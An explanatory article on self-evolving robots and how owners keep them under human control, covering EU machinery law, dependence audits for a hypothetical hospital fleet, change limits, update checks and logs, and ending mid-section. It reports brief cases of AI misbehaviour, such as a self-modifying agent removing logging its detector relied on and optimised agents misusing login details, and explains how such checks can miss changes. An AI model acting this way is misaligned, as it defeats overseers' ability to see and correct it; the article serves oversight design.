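# When to Stop Relying on Self-Evolving Robots, and How to Return Them to Human Control

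## What self-evolving robots are and what it means to stop relying on them

A self-evolving robot keeps changing its own software after its owner puts it to work. It makes lasting changes based on its experience on the job, such as failed grasps, blocked corridors or corrections from staff, and it starts at least some of those changes itself. Most robots don't do this, since their makers train them and then freeze their software before shipping them.

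Unlike a fixed robot, a self-evolving robot can keep changing after an inspector approves it, so the approval covers only the version the inspector saw. Later versions may work better, but they may also have picked up harmful behaviour that nobody intended, which researchers call misevolution. By then, the owner may have given up the older ways of doing the work.

Suppose a hospital group runs 200 robots that deliver medicines, blood samples, meals and linen. Together they make 6,000 deliveries a day, or 30 each. Every night the fleet's software uses the day's records to update the skills that all the robots will use in the morning. After a year the fleet may have run on 365 versions of those skills, and the group employs fewer porters than before the robots came.

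### Three tests for self-evolution

Engineers have long built machines that adjust themselves, so "self-evolving" needs a narrower definition. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a September survey of research on humanoid robots, sets three tests, all of which a change must pass to count as self-evolution.

The change must be driven by experience, which can be the robot's record of what it did, data it generated or human feedback, and it must address a specific weakness. It must also persist. A delivery robot that slows down on a wet floor and speeds up again afterwards has only reacted, whereas one that keeps a lower speed in that corridor from then on has changed. Finally, the change must be autonomous, meaning that the robot can start exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself, even if it also uses data that people collected beforehand.

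Autonomy is the hardest of these to apply. Nguyen and colleagues separate "active" self-evolution, which the robot initiates, from "passive" self-evolution, which starts only in response to outside data and control. The passive kind is hard to reconcile with a test that requires self-initiated change, yet it accounts for much of the field. Of the 32 representative methods in the survey's table, 18 are labeled passive. Many of those methods are closer to an ordinary update by the maker than to a robot rewriting its own skills.

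The tests for whether a robot is self-evolving concern where its changes come from, not whether a human approves them. If the hospital's engineers had to approve each nightly update, the fleet would still be self-evolving, though much more closely supervised.

### The five parts that can change

The survey describes a deployed robot as a set of five parts, any of which may change. The table adds an example of each from the hospital fleet.

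| Part | What it holds | A lasting change in a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The learned rules that turn sensor readings into movements and decisions | It passes people at a shorter distance |
| Perception | The software that interprets sensor data and estimates the robot's position and surroundings | It recognises a new type of bed |
| Memory | Stored skills, past experience and a learned model for predicting what an action will lead to | It keeps a new way of getting through a ward door |
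| Workflow | The way it divides a task into steps and plans them | It visits the laboratory before the pharmacy |
| Body model | Calibration and the known state of its shape, sensors and motors | It corrects for a worn wheel |

These parts depend on each other, so a change that looks small in one can alter behaviour elsewhere. For example, a new skill in memory may require a new policy to carry it out. The body model has no direct counterpart in software agents, which have no physical parts to wear down. Keeping it accurate sometimes requires forgetting. If a robot has learned to correct for a worn wheel, it should discard that correction once a technician replaces the wheel.

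Laboratory results show that such changes are possible and how much help they still need, though none of the figures here comes from years of service in a public building. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a four-legged robot running a system called DayDreamer learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, without a simulator, and then adapted to being pushed within ten minutes. Another system, HIL-SERL, reached 100% success on dexterous tasks after one to two and a half hours of real-world training in which a person corrected the robot. Without the corrections, its success fell to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. SkillsCrafter, a method for adding skills to a robot without overwriting the old ones, averaged 52% success across 18 skills.

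### Two loops: acting and updating

A self-evolving robot works on two timescales. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts while all five parts stay fixed. In the slow loop, which Nguyen and colleagues put at hours to months, accumulated experience produces a new version. They write the slow step as

s(τ+1) = E( s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ) )

Here s(τ) is the robot's five-part state in version τ, e(τ) is the experience it has collected since deployment, and E is the procedure that uses both to produce the next version. The settings of that procedure, such as how large a change it makes at a time, are θ(τ). These settings can also change, more slowly, according to a second equation, θ(τ+1) = F( θ(τ), e(τ) ). The robot can therefore change how it updates itself, and a record of only its new skills would not show this.

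The slow loop should aim for a trade-off. The survey's objective adds up the useful work done under each version and subtracts two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing competence the robot already had. It also requires every version to stay inside a safe region. The formula doesn't include weights for the two penalties, so somebody has to choose them.

The nightly update schedule gives staff a few hours to review each version of the hospital fleet's skills. During the day the robots run on one set of skills, which staff can test, compare with earlier sets and restore if necessary. Some methods leave far less time. TTT-Parkour, another system in the survey, scans new terrain, rebuilds it in simulation and retrains the robot on it in under ten minutes, which is too short for much human review.

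### Frozen robots, updated robots and robots that update themselves

A frozen robot keeps the software it was delivered with. That makes it easier to approve but does not make it permanently safe. Its performance can still decline as the building, its tasks, and its own joints and sensors change.

When the maker updates a robot, engineers collect data, then train, test and release a new version. That version may differ from the old one as much as any the robot could produce itself, but an identifiable organisation decided to release it and can say what it tested. A robot that updates itself can switch to a new version without anyone deciding to release it, unless its owner has built that decision into the process.

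Most deployed robots still appear not to learn in operation. Nguyen and colleagues state this of humanoids, and Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, says that only a small subset of AI applications in machinery keep learning in operation. Neither source gives a count.

Research on self-evolution has so far concentrated on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks. Nguyen and colleagues give this as a reason for their survey, because a software agent, unlike a robot, has no body that can change over the years and no physical safety limits to respect in real time. Findings about software agents therefore carry over to robots only in part. They apply most directly to a robot's planning software, since some humanoids already use language models to break tasks into steps.

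### How European machinery law uses the term

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also uses the term, referring to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It will apply from 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give 14 January, but according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the dates in the first published text were miscalculated and were corrected in July 2023.

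The term has two effects, and the narrower one has drawn most of the attention. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. Two of them involve self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning: safety components sold separately, and machines with such systems built in. Both apply only if the self-evolving system ensures a safety function, meaning one that protects against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Software that detects a patient in the corridor and triggers the brakes would qualify, but software that learns the quickest route to the pharmacy would not. The hospital's fleet could therefore change its routes and delivery order every night without falling into a category that requires an outside assessor.

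The broader effect comes from Annex III, the part of the European Union's Machinery Regulation that contains the essential safety requirements. It sets duties for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not an outside body has to assess them:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
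- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it inherently safe.

Annex III also bars changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including hazards that are foreseeable as part of the machine's "intended evolution". A manufacturer can describe the kinds of skill a delivery robot is meant to acquire, but will find it much harder to list what 365 updates in a real hospital might produce.

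The Regulation requires a log of safety software versions, with each entry available for five years. That log and the decision data serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so a hospital that wants to follow changes in its own fleet should secure access to the data by contract. The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that affects safety, and that requires new protective measures. On that wording, a nightly update that works as designed would normally not count.

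#### Does a trained but frozen model count?

Article 3 of the Regulation defines 38 terms, but self-evolving behaviour is not among them, and its meaning is disputed. Intertek argues that the law applies based on what a system can do, not when it learned. On this view, a neural network that engineers trained and then froze still shows self-evolving behaviour, because its responses emerged from learning and are hard to predict fully. Almost every safety component based on machine learning would then need outside assessment.

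The argument has some force, since an unpredictable frozen network can hurt someone as badly as one that keeps learning. But Intertek sells testing and AI assurance services, and it refers to "expert interpretations" without naming the experts. The wording of Annex III also fits the narrower reading better. It refers to evolution during the machine's lifecycle and to changes the machine generates in a learning phase, which make little sense for software that cannot change. A frozen network would also fail the survey's tests for self-evolution, because it makes no lasting change to itself after deployment.

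Official guidance may settle the question. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected the European Commission to issue it in 2026, and IBF Solutions reports that draft chapters on Annex III exist but may still change. Until the final text appears, a manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function would be prudent to plan for outside assessment.

#### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept the self-evolving wording but changed how AI rules apply to machinery. Machinery had been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Most of those high-risk rules no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

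In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the arrangement leaves AI safety functions in machines without equivalent AI-specific rules for two years, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over the safeguards. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery under the Act would not have brought them in any sooner. The concern about the safeguards remains valid until the Commission publishes its text. Meanwhile, EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, points out that the duties already in Annex III apply in full even though no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet.

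### Ending reliance, stopping the machine and restoring control

The legal duty to keep a machine correctable assumes that someone can still correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the opposite case, loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it keeps attention on catastrophic cases. The threshold is very high for a fleet of delivery robots, and the definition applies to them only by extension, since their software need not be general-purpose AI.

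*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology that is easier to apply to a hospital. Control is lost when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. An operator can rehearse that return to find out whether it works. Even so, an AI policy practitioner the researchers interviewed called the concept "poorly defined to date".

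People can also lose control of robots that don't resist them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where a system gets around or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or face competitive pressure. The hospital could lose control passively even if its robots obeyed every command.

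For this reason, it helps to distinguish three acts that people often treat as one. Ending reliance means that the work no longer depends on the robots. The 6,000 deliveries reach the wards by other means, or the hospital has decided which of them it can do without. The robots may still be running while this happens. Stopping the machine means that the robots stop moving and their software stops acting. That can take seconds, but if the hospital still relies on the fleet, an average of 250 deliveries are then missed every hour.

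Restoring human control means people can again decide what the robots do, see and correct changes to them, and go back to a version they have approved. Pressing a stop button does not achieve this. If the server that prepares the nightly update keeps working while the robots are in their charging bays, the fleet will start the next morning with skills nobody has checked. The hospital might regain control by switching off the updates and reinstalling the last approved version during a quiet hour, without stopping any deliveries.

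The three acts depend on each other in practice. A law that lets an official order a shutdown provides only for stopping the robots, and the official will hesitate to give the order if no one is left to carry blood samples to the laboratory.

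## Measuring dependence and keeping the means to work without robots

Managers may be right to delay or refuse a stop that would leave wards without deliveries, because a missed dose can harm a patient today, while a suspicious update may never harm anyone. A hospital or city therefore has to prepare to work without its robots before it has a reason to stop them, and the better it prepares, the earlier it can safely stop them.

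Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes the same problem for AI in general in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a news-agency report. An operator can stop an AI agent by cutting off its computing power. But as institutions build AI into more of their daily work, doing so also halts legitimate services, at a cost Papernot calls "enormous". The hospital would face this problem if the fleet's software shared servers with the bed-booking system.

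Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, says in the same report that the debate about kill switches can feed the misleading idea that the greatest risk is that AI will develop a will of its own. He considers growing dependence the more concrete risk. Neither man offers measurements, but a hospital can at least measure dependence now.

### The dependence audit

A dependence audit is an inventory of what would stop if the robots did. It has five steps:

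1. List the functions the robots perform. The delivery log is a start, but staff should add jobs that it leaves out, such as recording the temperature of medicines on the way. In a self-evolving fleet the list goes out of date, because an update can change how the robots divide up their work.
2. Decide how long each function can be interrupted. Clinicians should set these times, since the fleet's manager doesn't know how long a blood sample keeps. A ward that has run down its medicine cupboard because a robot calls every few hours can wait less long than it used to.
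3. Name the people who could take over, and count only those who can drop their present work. A porter who is moving patients to surgery is not available to carry linen.
4. Check that these people have the skills, tools and records they would need. They need trolleys, keys to the pharmacy hatch and a list of who is waiting for what. If that list exists only on the fleet's server, it may disappear at the moment of the stop.
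5. Find out what else would fail at the same time. A power cut that stops the robots may also stop the lifts, and porters on the stairs will be slower.

For the hospital group, the result might look like the table below. The waiting times and the split between types of delivery are illustrative. The last column is based on an assumed 40 deliveries per porter per day.

| Delivery | Number per day | Can wait | Porters needed |
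|---|---|---|---|
| Blood samples | 800 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Urgent medicines | 1,000 | 1 hour | 25 |
| Meals | 1,200 | 3 hours | 30 |
| Routine medicines | 1,400 | 1 day | 35 |
| Linen | 1,600 | 2 days | 40 |
| Total | 6,000 | | 150 |

Fallback capacity is the share of the robots' work that people or simpler machines can take over at once. Suppose the hospital can put 60 porters on this work each day. They can make 2,400 of the 6,000 deliveries, so the fallback capacity is 40%. That covers all 1,800 urgent deliveries (the blood samples and urgent medicines) and 600 others, leaving a backlog of 3,600 a day. To cover everything, the hospital would need 90 more porters.

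The 40% figure is of little use without a duration, because deliveries that can wait in the morning become urgent later. For the first few hours, 45 porters are enough. The hospital needs 75 by the first mealtime, 110 after a day, and all 150 after two days. If kitchen staff carry the other 600 meals, the 60 porters can keep the hospital going for about a day. After that, the hospital has to borrow staff, cut back its services or restart the robots.

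Daily totals also don't show when demand peaks. If their shifts are spread evenly over 24 hours, 60 porters can make 100 deliveries an hour, which is more than the average of 75 urgent ones. But if the morning blood round doubles urgent demand to 150 an hour, they will fall behind unless more of them work in the morning and fewer at night.

A stop also creates a backlog. After two days the hospital would have missed 7,200 deliveries, and robots that return to their usual 6,000 a day have no spare capacity to catch up. The porters would have to stay on for up to three more days to clear the backlog, or somewhat less because missed meals would no longer need delivering.

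### When the fallback fails along with the robots

A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the fifth step matters. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at darkened traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already congested. Waymo then paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

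That account doesn't give the number of cars that stalled, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo was still not disclosing it in January. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car may account for several of those stoppages.

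The accounts also differ on how many cars people had to move by hand. Officials said more than 60, while Waymo told California's regulator that it knew of two that first responders had moved. The figures may not conflict, since Waymo's covers only cars moved by first responders during the peak of the outage.

The effect on emergency services is harder to establish. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, reported three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, but conceded that the city's records could not show the full effect. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a public hearing and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on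 its hotline for first responders.

The weak point was the human fallback, which had too little capacity for a day when many cars needed help at once. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars had learned something harmful. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A hospital would have the same weakness if it relied on a handful of technicians to free stuck robots one at a time, and those robots would also be standing in the corridors that porters need.

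Waymo promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders. It also began an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Whether people can still do the work

The audit may list 60 porters who could take over, but some may have forgotten how, and newer staff may never have learned. The most detailed evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

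The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

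This kind of comparison can show that detection fell after the centres introduced AI, but not that the AI caused the fall, because other changes in those months could have contributed. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients before and after probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The design also can't separate lost skill from reduced attention.

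A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers withdrew it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

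| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI was introduced. This does not prove that skills survive, partly because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

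Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the measurements explains why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people work unaided again. That would only partly reassure a hospital, because an emergency stop takes people from assisted to unassisted work overnight, and urgent deliveries depend on them most on the first day.

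Evidence on longer periods is thin. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The same article reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Because it assigned the assistant at random, this trial supports a causal claim better than the Polish study does. However, it measured how much people learned from one task, not whether they lost skills they already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct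 evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

None of this research concerns porters, whose work is easier to relearn than colonoscopy. They still need to know which lift reaches the laboratory and where to leave each ward's medicines. The hospital can calculate how much speed porters could lose before deliveries run late. If porters who are out of practice make 30 deliveries a day each instead of 40, 60 of them can make exactly the required 1,800, and any further slowdown would delay blood samples or medicines.

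### Losing control without a breakdown

A hospital can also lose its fallback through a series of reasonable decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control to AI in this way, without a sudden failure or an AI that seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because little gets done without their work. If AI does the work instead, people lose that second kind of influence. The first kind then weakens too, because people who earn less have less to spend and strikes no longer hurt anyone. Competition drives the process, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that the pressures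 reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

Fallback capacity can shrink through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." People and firms stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to replace, so the skills decline before the machines are ready. The hospital might stop training porters because it plans to buy more robots next year. Stopping the fleet would then become harder each year, even though nobody had decided to make it impossible.

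In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He says they leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them, including protest, political conflict and changes of mind, which could slow or reverse the problem. He also argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do, so resistance may begin long before machines have replaced them.

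Events in San Francisco partly support Jedlička. After the power cut, city supervisors questioned Waymo at a public hearing. One ride-hail driver told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5% of the state's ride-hail vehicles. After another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, a supervisor sent the company a letter of inquiry, according to KQED.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection, accepting that people may notice what is happening but doubting that they could coordinate to stop it while the same economic pressures act on politics and culture. Both papers rest on theory and historical examples, and neither measures how fast human influence is shrinking. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Resistance can restore control if people are still able to do the work by then, but a new law cannot immediately provide trained porters. A hospital can track whether its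 staff could still do the work by repeating the audit every year. If fallback capacity falls from 40% to 30% without anyone deciding it should, the hospital is on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Ways to keep fallback capacity, and their costs

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that the value of AI is what remains after subtracting the cost of accidents and disruption. He expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, because failures in complex, closely connected systems combine in ways nobody foresees. On that view, the cost of keeping spare porters is part of the cost of the robot fleet, even if the porters seem unnecessary while the robots work. Jackson writes about firms and nations and doesn't price particular measures, so the comparison below uses the hospital's own numbers.

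| Measure | Effect on fallback capacity | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | Stays at 40%, but the hospital learns whether the figure is real | Staff time and late deliveries during the drill | A drill on a quiet day hides shortages |
| Reserve staff | 90 more porters raise it to 100% | Wages or on-call pay, and training | Staff borrowed from other departments leave their own work undone |
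| Two suppliers | With 100 robots each, stopping one fleet leaves 90% of deliveries covered | Two contracts, two sets of spare parts and twice as many updates to check | One power or network failure can stop both fleets |
| Simpler machines | A pneumatic tube for the 800 blood samples raises it to 53% | Installation, and maintenance even when little used | It carries only small items and needs power |

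Drills are the cheapest of these and should come first, because the other figures depend on their results. Stopping the whole fleet for an average hour would affect 250 deliveries, of which the porters could make about 100, so it would be sensible to begin with one ward. Staff should count deliveries and record delays, since taking part in a drill doesn't prove that anyone is still fast enough. Occasional practice may not preserve skills. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to skill loss.

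Reserve staff give the most complete cover, but they probably cost the most if the hospital employs them full time. The hospital would need 50 of the 90 after one day and the other 40 after two, based on the waiting times in the audit and with kitchen staff helping at mealtimes. Trained staff from other departments could fill many of those places at a day's notice. The hospital would have to set aside hours for training and postpone some work, but it wouldn't have to pay 90 permanent salaries.

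The 90% for two suppliers consists of 3,000 deliveries by the fleet that keeps running and 2,400 by porters. It holds only if the two fleets fail separately. A harmful update from one supplier would normally affect only its own fleet, but if both suppliers build on the same AI model, a fault in that model could force the hospital to stop all 200 robots. Before signing the second contract, the hospital should ask whether the suppliers share a model.

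A simpler machine makes most sense where the work is urgent and always the same. The tube would move the blood samples that take 20 porters to carry, and its software doesn't need to learn. Those porters could then carry meals. The hospital would still need a way to move the samples by hand during a power cut.

A hospital with little money could start with drills, train a reserve from its existing staff and put off the larger purchases until the drills show where deliveries fail. It should also repeat the audit before it lets any of the 60 porters go.

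## Setting limits on self-modification and detecting changes beyond them

A hospital with enough porters can keep running when it stops its robots, but its staff still have to notice when the robots have changed in a way nobody approved. To do that, they need written limits on which changes are acceptable, a record of every change, and tests of whether each change made the robots less safe.

### The permitted-change limit

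The permitted-change limit sets out in writing what a system may change about itself without new human approval. It should cover each of a robot's five parts separately, because the freedom to change may be useful in one part but dangerous in another. The table shows one possible limit for the delivery fleet. Its last row covers the settings that control how the fleet updates itself.

| Part | Free to change | Only after a test | Only with human approval |
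|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Speed in empty corridors, up to a fixed maximum | Steering around beds and trolleys | The maximum speed, or the minimum distance from people |
| Perception | The map of parked equipment | Recognition of a new type of bed | Detection of people |
| Memory | Facts that expire, such as a blocked corridor | New skills built from approved movements | New tools, or new connections to lifts and hospital software |
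| Workflow | The order of linen deliveries | The order of urgent deliveries | Dropping a step, such as a temperature check |
| Body model | Small corrections for wear | Larger corrections, or any correction after a repair | Use of a new type of arm, wheel or sensor |
| Update settings | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

A change's column depends on how much harm it could do before staff noticed and reversed it. A robot that wrongly remembers a blocked corridor loses a few minutes, while one that no longer recognises a person lying on the floor may injure someone. Any change the table doesn't list should need approval, since the fleet may make changes that nobody anticipated. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be kept within its defined task and movement space, and the table sets more detailed limits within that boundary.

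Memory needs more care than it seems to, because some entries change how the robots act. The fleet can record that a corridor is blocked and let the entry expire at midnight. But it should not be free to store lessons about how to act, such as "Deliveries get better ratings when I skip the temperature check", which could affect every later delivery.

New tools need approval because a fleet is unlikely to discard them later. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tool development as a ratchet because self-evolving agents almost never discard a capability. A dangerous tool that proves useful therefore persists in later versions. This argument concerns software agents, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites robots that also acquired handling skills outside their training.

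The limits should be fixed and should apply to the total change since the baseline, the last version people approved. An update that lets robots pass people one centimetre closer would look harmless, but a rule that only restricts the size of each update would allow 30 of these in a row, which together would let robots pass 30 centimetres closer.

### Checking an update before the robots adopt it

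Nguyen and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. They define an "admissible region", written C(s(τ)), which contains the updates that a robot in its present state s(τ) may adopt. They describe five layers of protection, and the first four test each proposed update in turn:

1. A trust region limits how far one update can move the robot from its present state, so that people can still detect and reverse a harmful change.
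2. A verification gate tries out the updated robot in a physics simulator or in a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the robot's actions will lead to.
3. A monotonicity check rejects any update that weakens a protected safety skill, even if the robot's overall performance improves.
4. An alignment check compares the robot's goals with what its operators and users intend. This matters most when a robot writes its own goals.
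5. A human envelope surrounds the whole process. It lets people pause the updates, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts against change, and it still works after the robot has adopted an update.

Nguyen and colleagues assembled these layers from separate lines of research. To their knowledge, no humanoid system yet enforces the monotonicity check, so a robot could improve on average while losing a rarely used skill that protects people.

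The simulated trial can pass an unsafe skill if the robot's body model is wrong. For example, a delivery robot with worn brakes might need 80 centimetres to stop while its body model is still set to 50. A new skill that leaves 60 centimetres to stop in front of a patient would pass in simulation but cause a collision in the corridor. Every other skill the robot tests with the same body model could contain the same error.

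Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat drift in the body model as an additional route to misevolution, which research on software agents does not cover. A robot that revises its body model also changes the test that its next updates must pass. The hospital needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on anything the robots have learned. A technician could measure the stopping distances of a few robots every week and compare them with the figures in their body models.

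The size of the permitted update can also depend on how certain the world model's predictions are. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with a new gripper. Its world model learned from the old hand, so its predictions about grasping are uncertain, and the trust region should allow only a small correction. After a few attempts the robot checks the correction again, and it may make larger corrections as its predictions improve. This works only if the robot estimates its uncertainty correctly, because an overconfident robot would allow itself large changes when it should make small ones.

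### A working model from medical devices

Regulators already use a limit of this kind. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety. A law of December 2022 lets the manufacturer ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that plans for devices with AI contain three parts, which would also suit a robot fleet:

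- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. For the hospital, one entry might allow the fleet to learn new routes between wards at no more than its present maximum speed.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, and what result the change must achieve. The new routes might have to pass 300 simulated deliveries without a collision.
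- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. Faster routes might take robots past the entrance to the emergency department, for example.

The December 2024 version of the guidance covers software that updates itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers limit the range of those updates. It also asks how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own site. A hospital should ask the same questions, because if each of 200 robots learned separately, staff would have up to 200 new versions to check each morning.

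The guidance is advisory, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action. The FDA considers it a deviation if the manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan, for example because retraining fails or a new version misses its performance target. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The hospital's fleet must therefore never be able to widen its own permitted-change limit, so the table reserves all changes to the update settings for people.

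The FDA's model fits self-evolving robots imperfectly. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but a self-evolving robot is appealing because it finds improvements nobody listed. Nguyen and colleagues state that nobody can specify every change to such a robot in advance. A plan can still define ranges and tests instead of individual changes, and refer any change outside them to a person. The fleet would then improve more slowly, and the hospital would have to decide whether the robots' remaining freedom to change is worth the supervision it requires.

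### Signatures, hashes and update logs

Once a limit exists, staff need to know what the fleet has changed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. If the robots load only files with a valid signature and the fleet has no access to the key, a version that nobody approved cannot run.

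Some hashes in a self-evolving fleet change every night by design, so a new hash alone does not indicate a problem. Staff should hash each part separately and compare the results with the update log. If the log shows a new delivery order, only the workflow file should have changed. If the file for detecting people has also changed, a change has gone beyond the limit.

Each log entry should state the version, the parts that changed, the experience that prompted the change, the test results and the name of anyone who approved it. The fleet should be able to add entries but not alter or delete them. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) mentions a case that shows why: the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, removed logging that its detector of invented answers relied on.

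Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is still no agreed way to audit a robot's changes to itself. They expect audits to be easier when a robot changes readable code or small add-on modules, and harder when it changes the millions of numbers inside its main model. A hospital buying a self-evolving fleet could make it a condition of purchase that the robots change themselves only in the ways that are easier to audit.

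Integrity checks can miss changes even when they work perfectly. They cover only the files someone chose to include, so a hash of the main model stays the same when an agent adds notes to its memory. They also can't show what a change does. In one study, So and colleagues made three runs of GEPA, a program that automatically improves an agent's instructions. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, so a hash of the rules would have matched each time. Two of the three resulting agents nevertheless misused other people's login details when the researchers moved them to a weaker model, a problem that only tests of behaviour could have revealed.

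### How software agents became less safe

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of such tests, which examined what happened when agents changed their memory, model, workflow or tools. The agents were software built on language models from 2025 or earlier, not robots.

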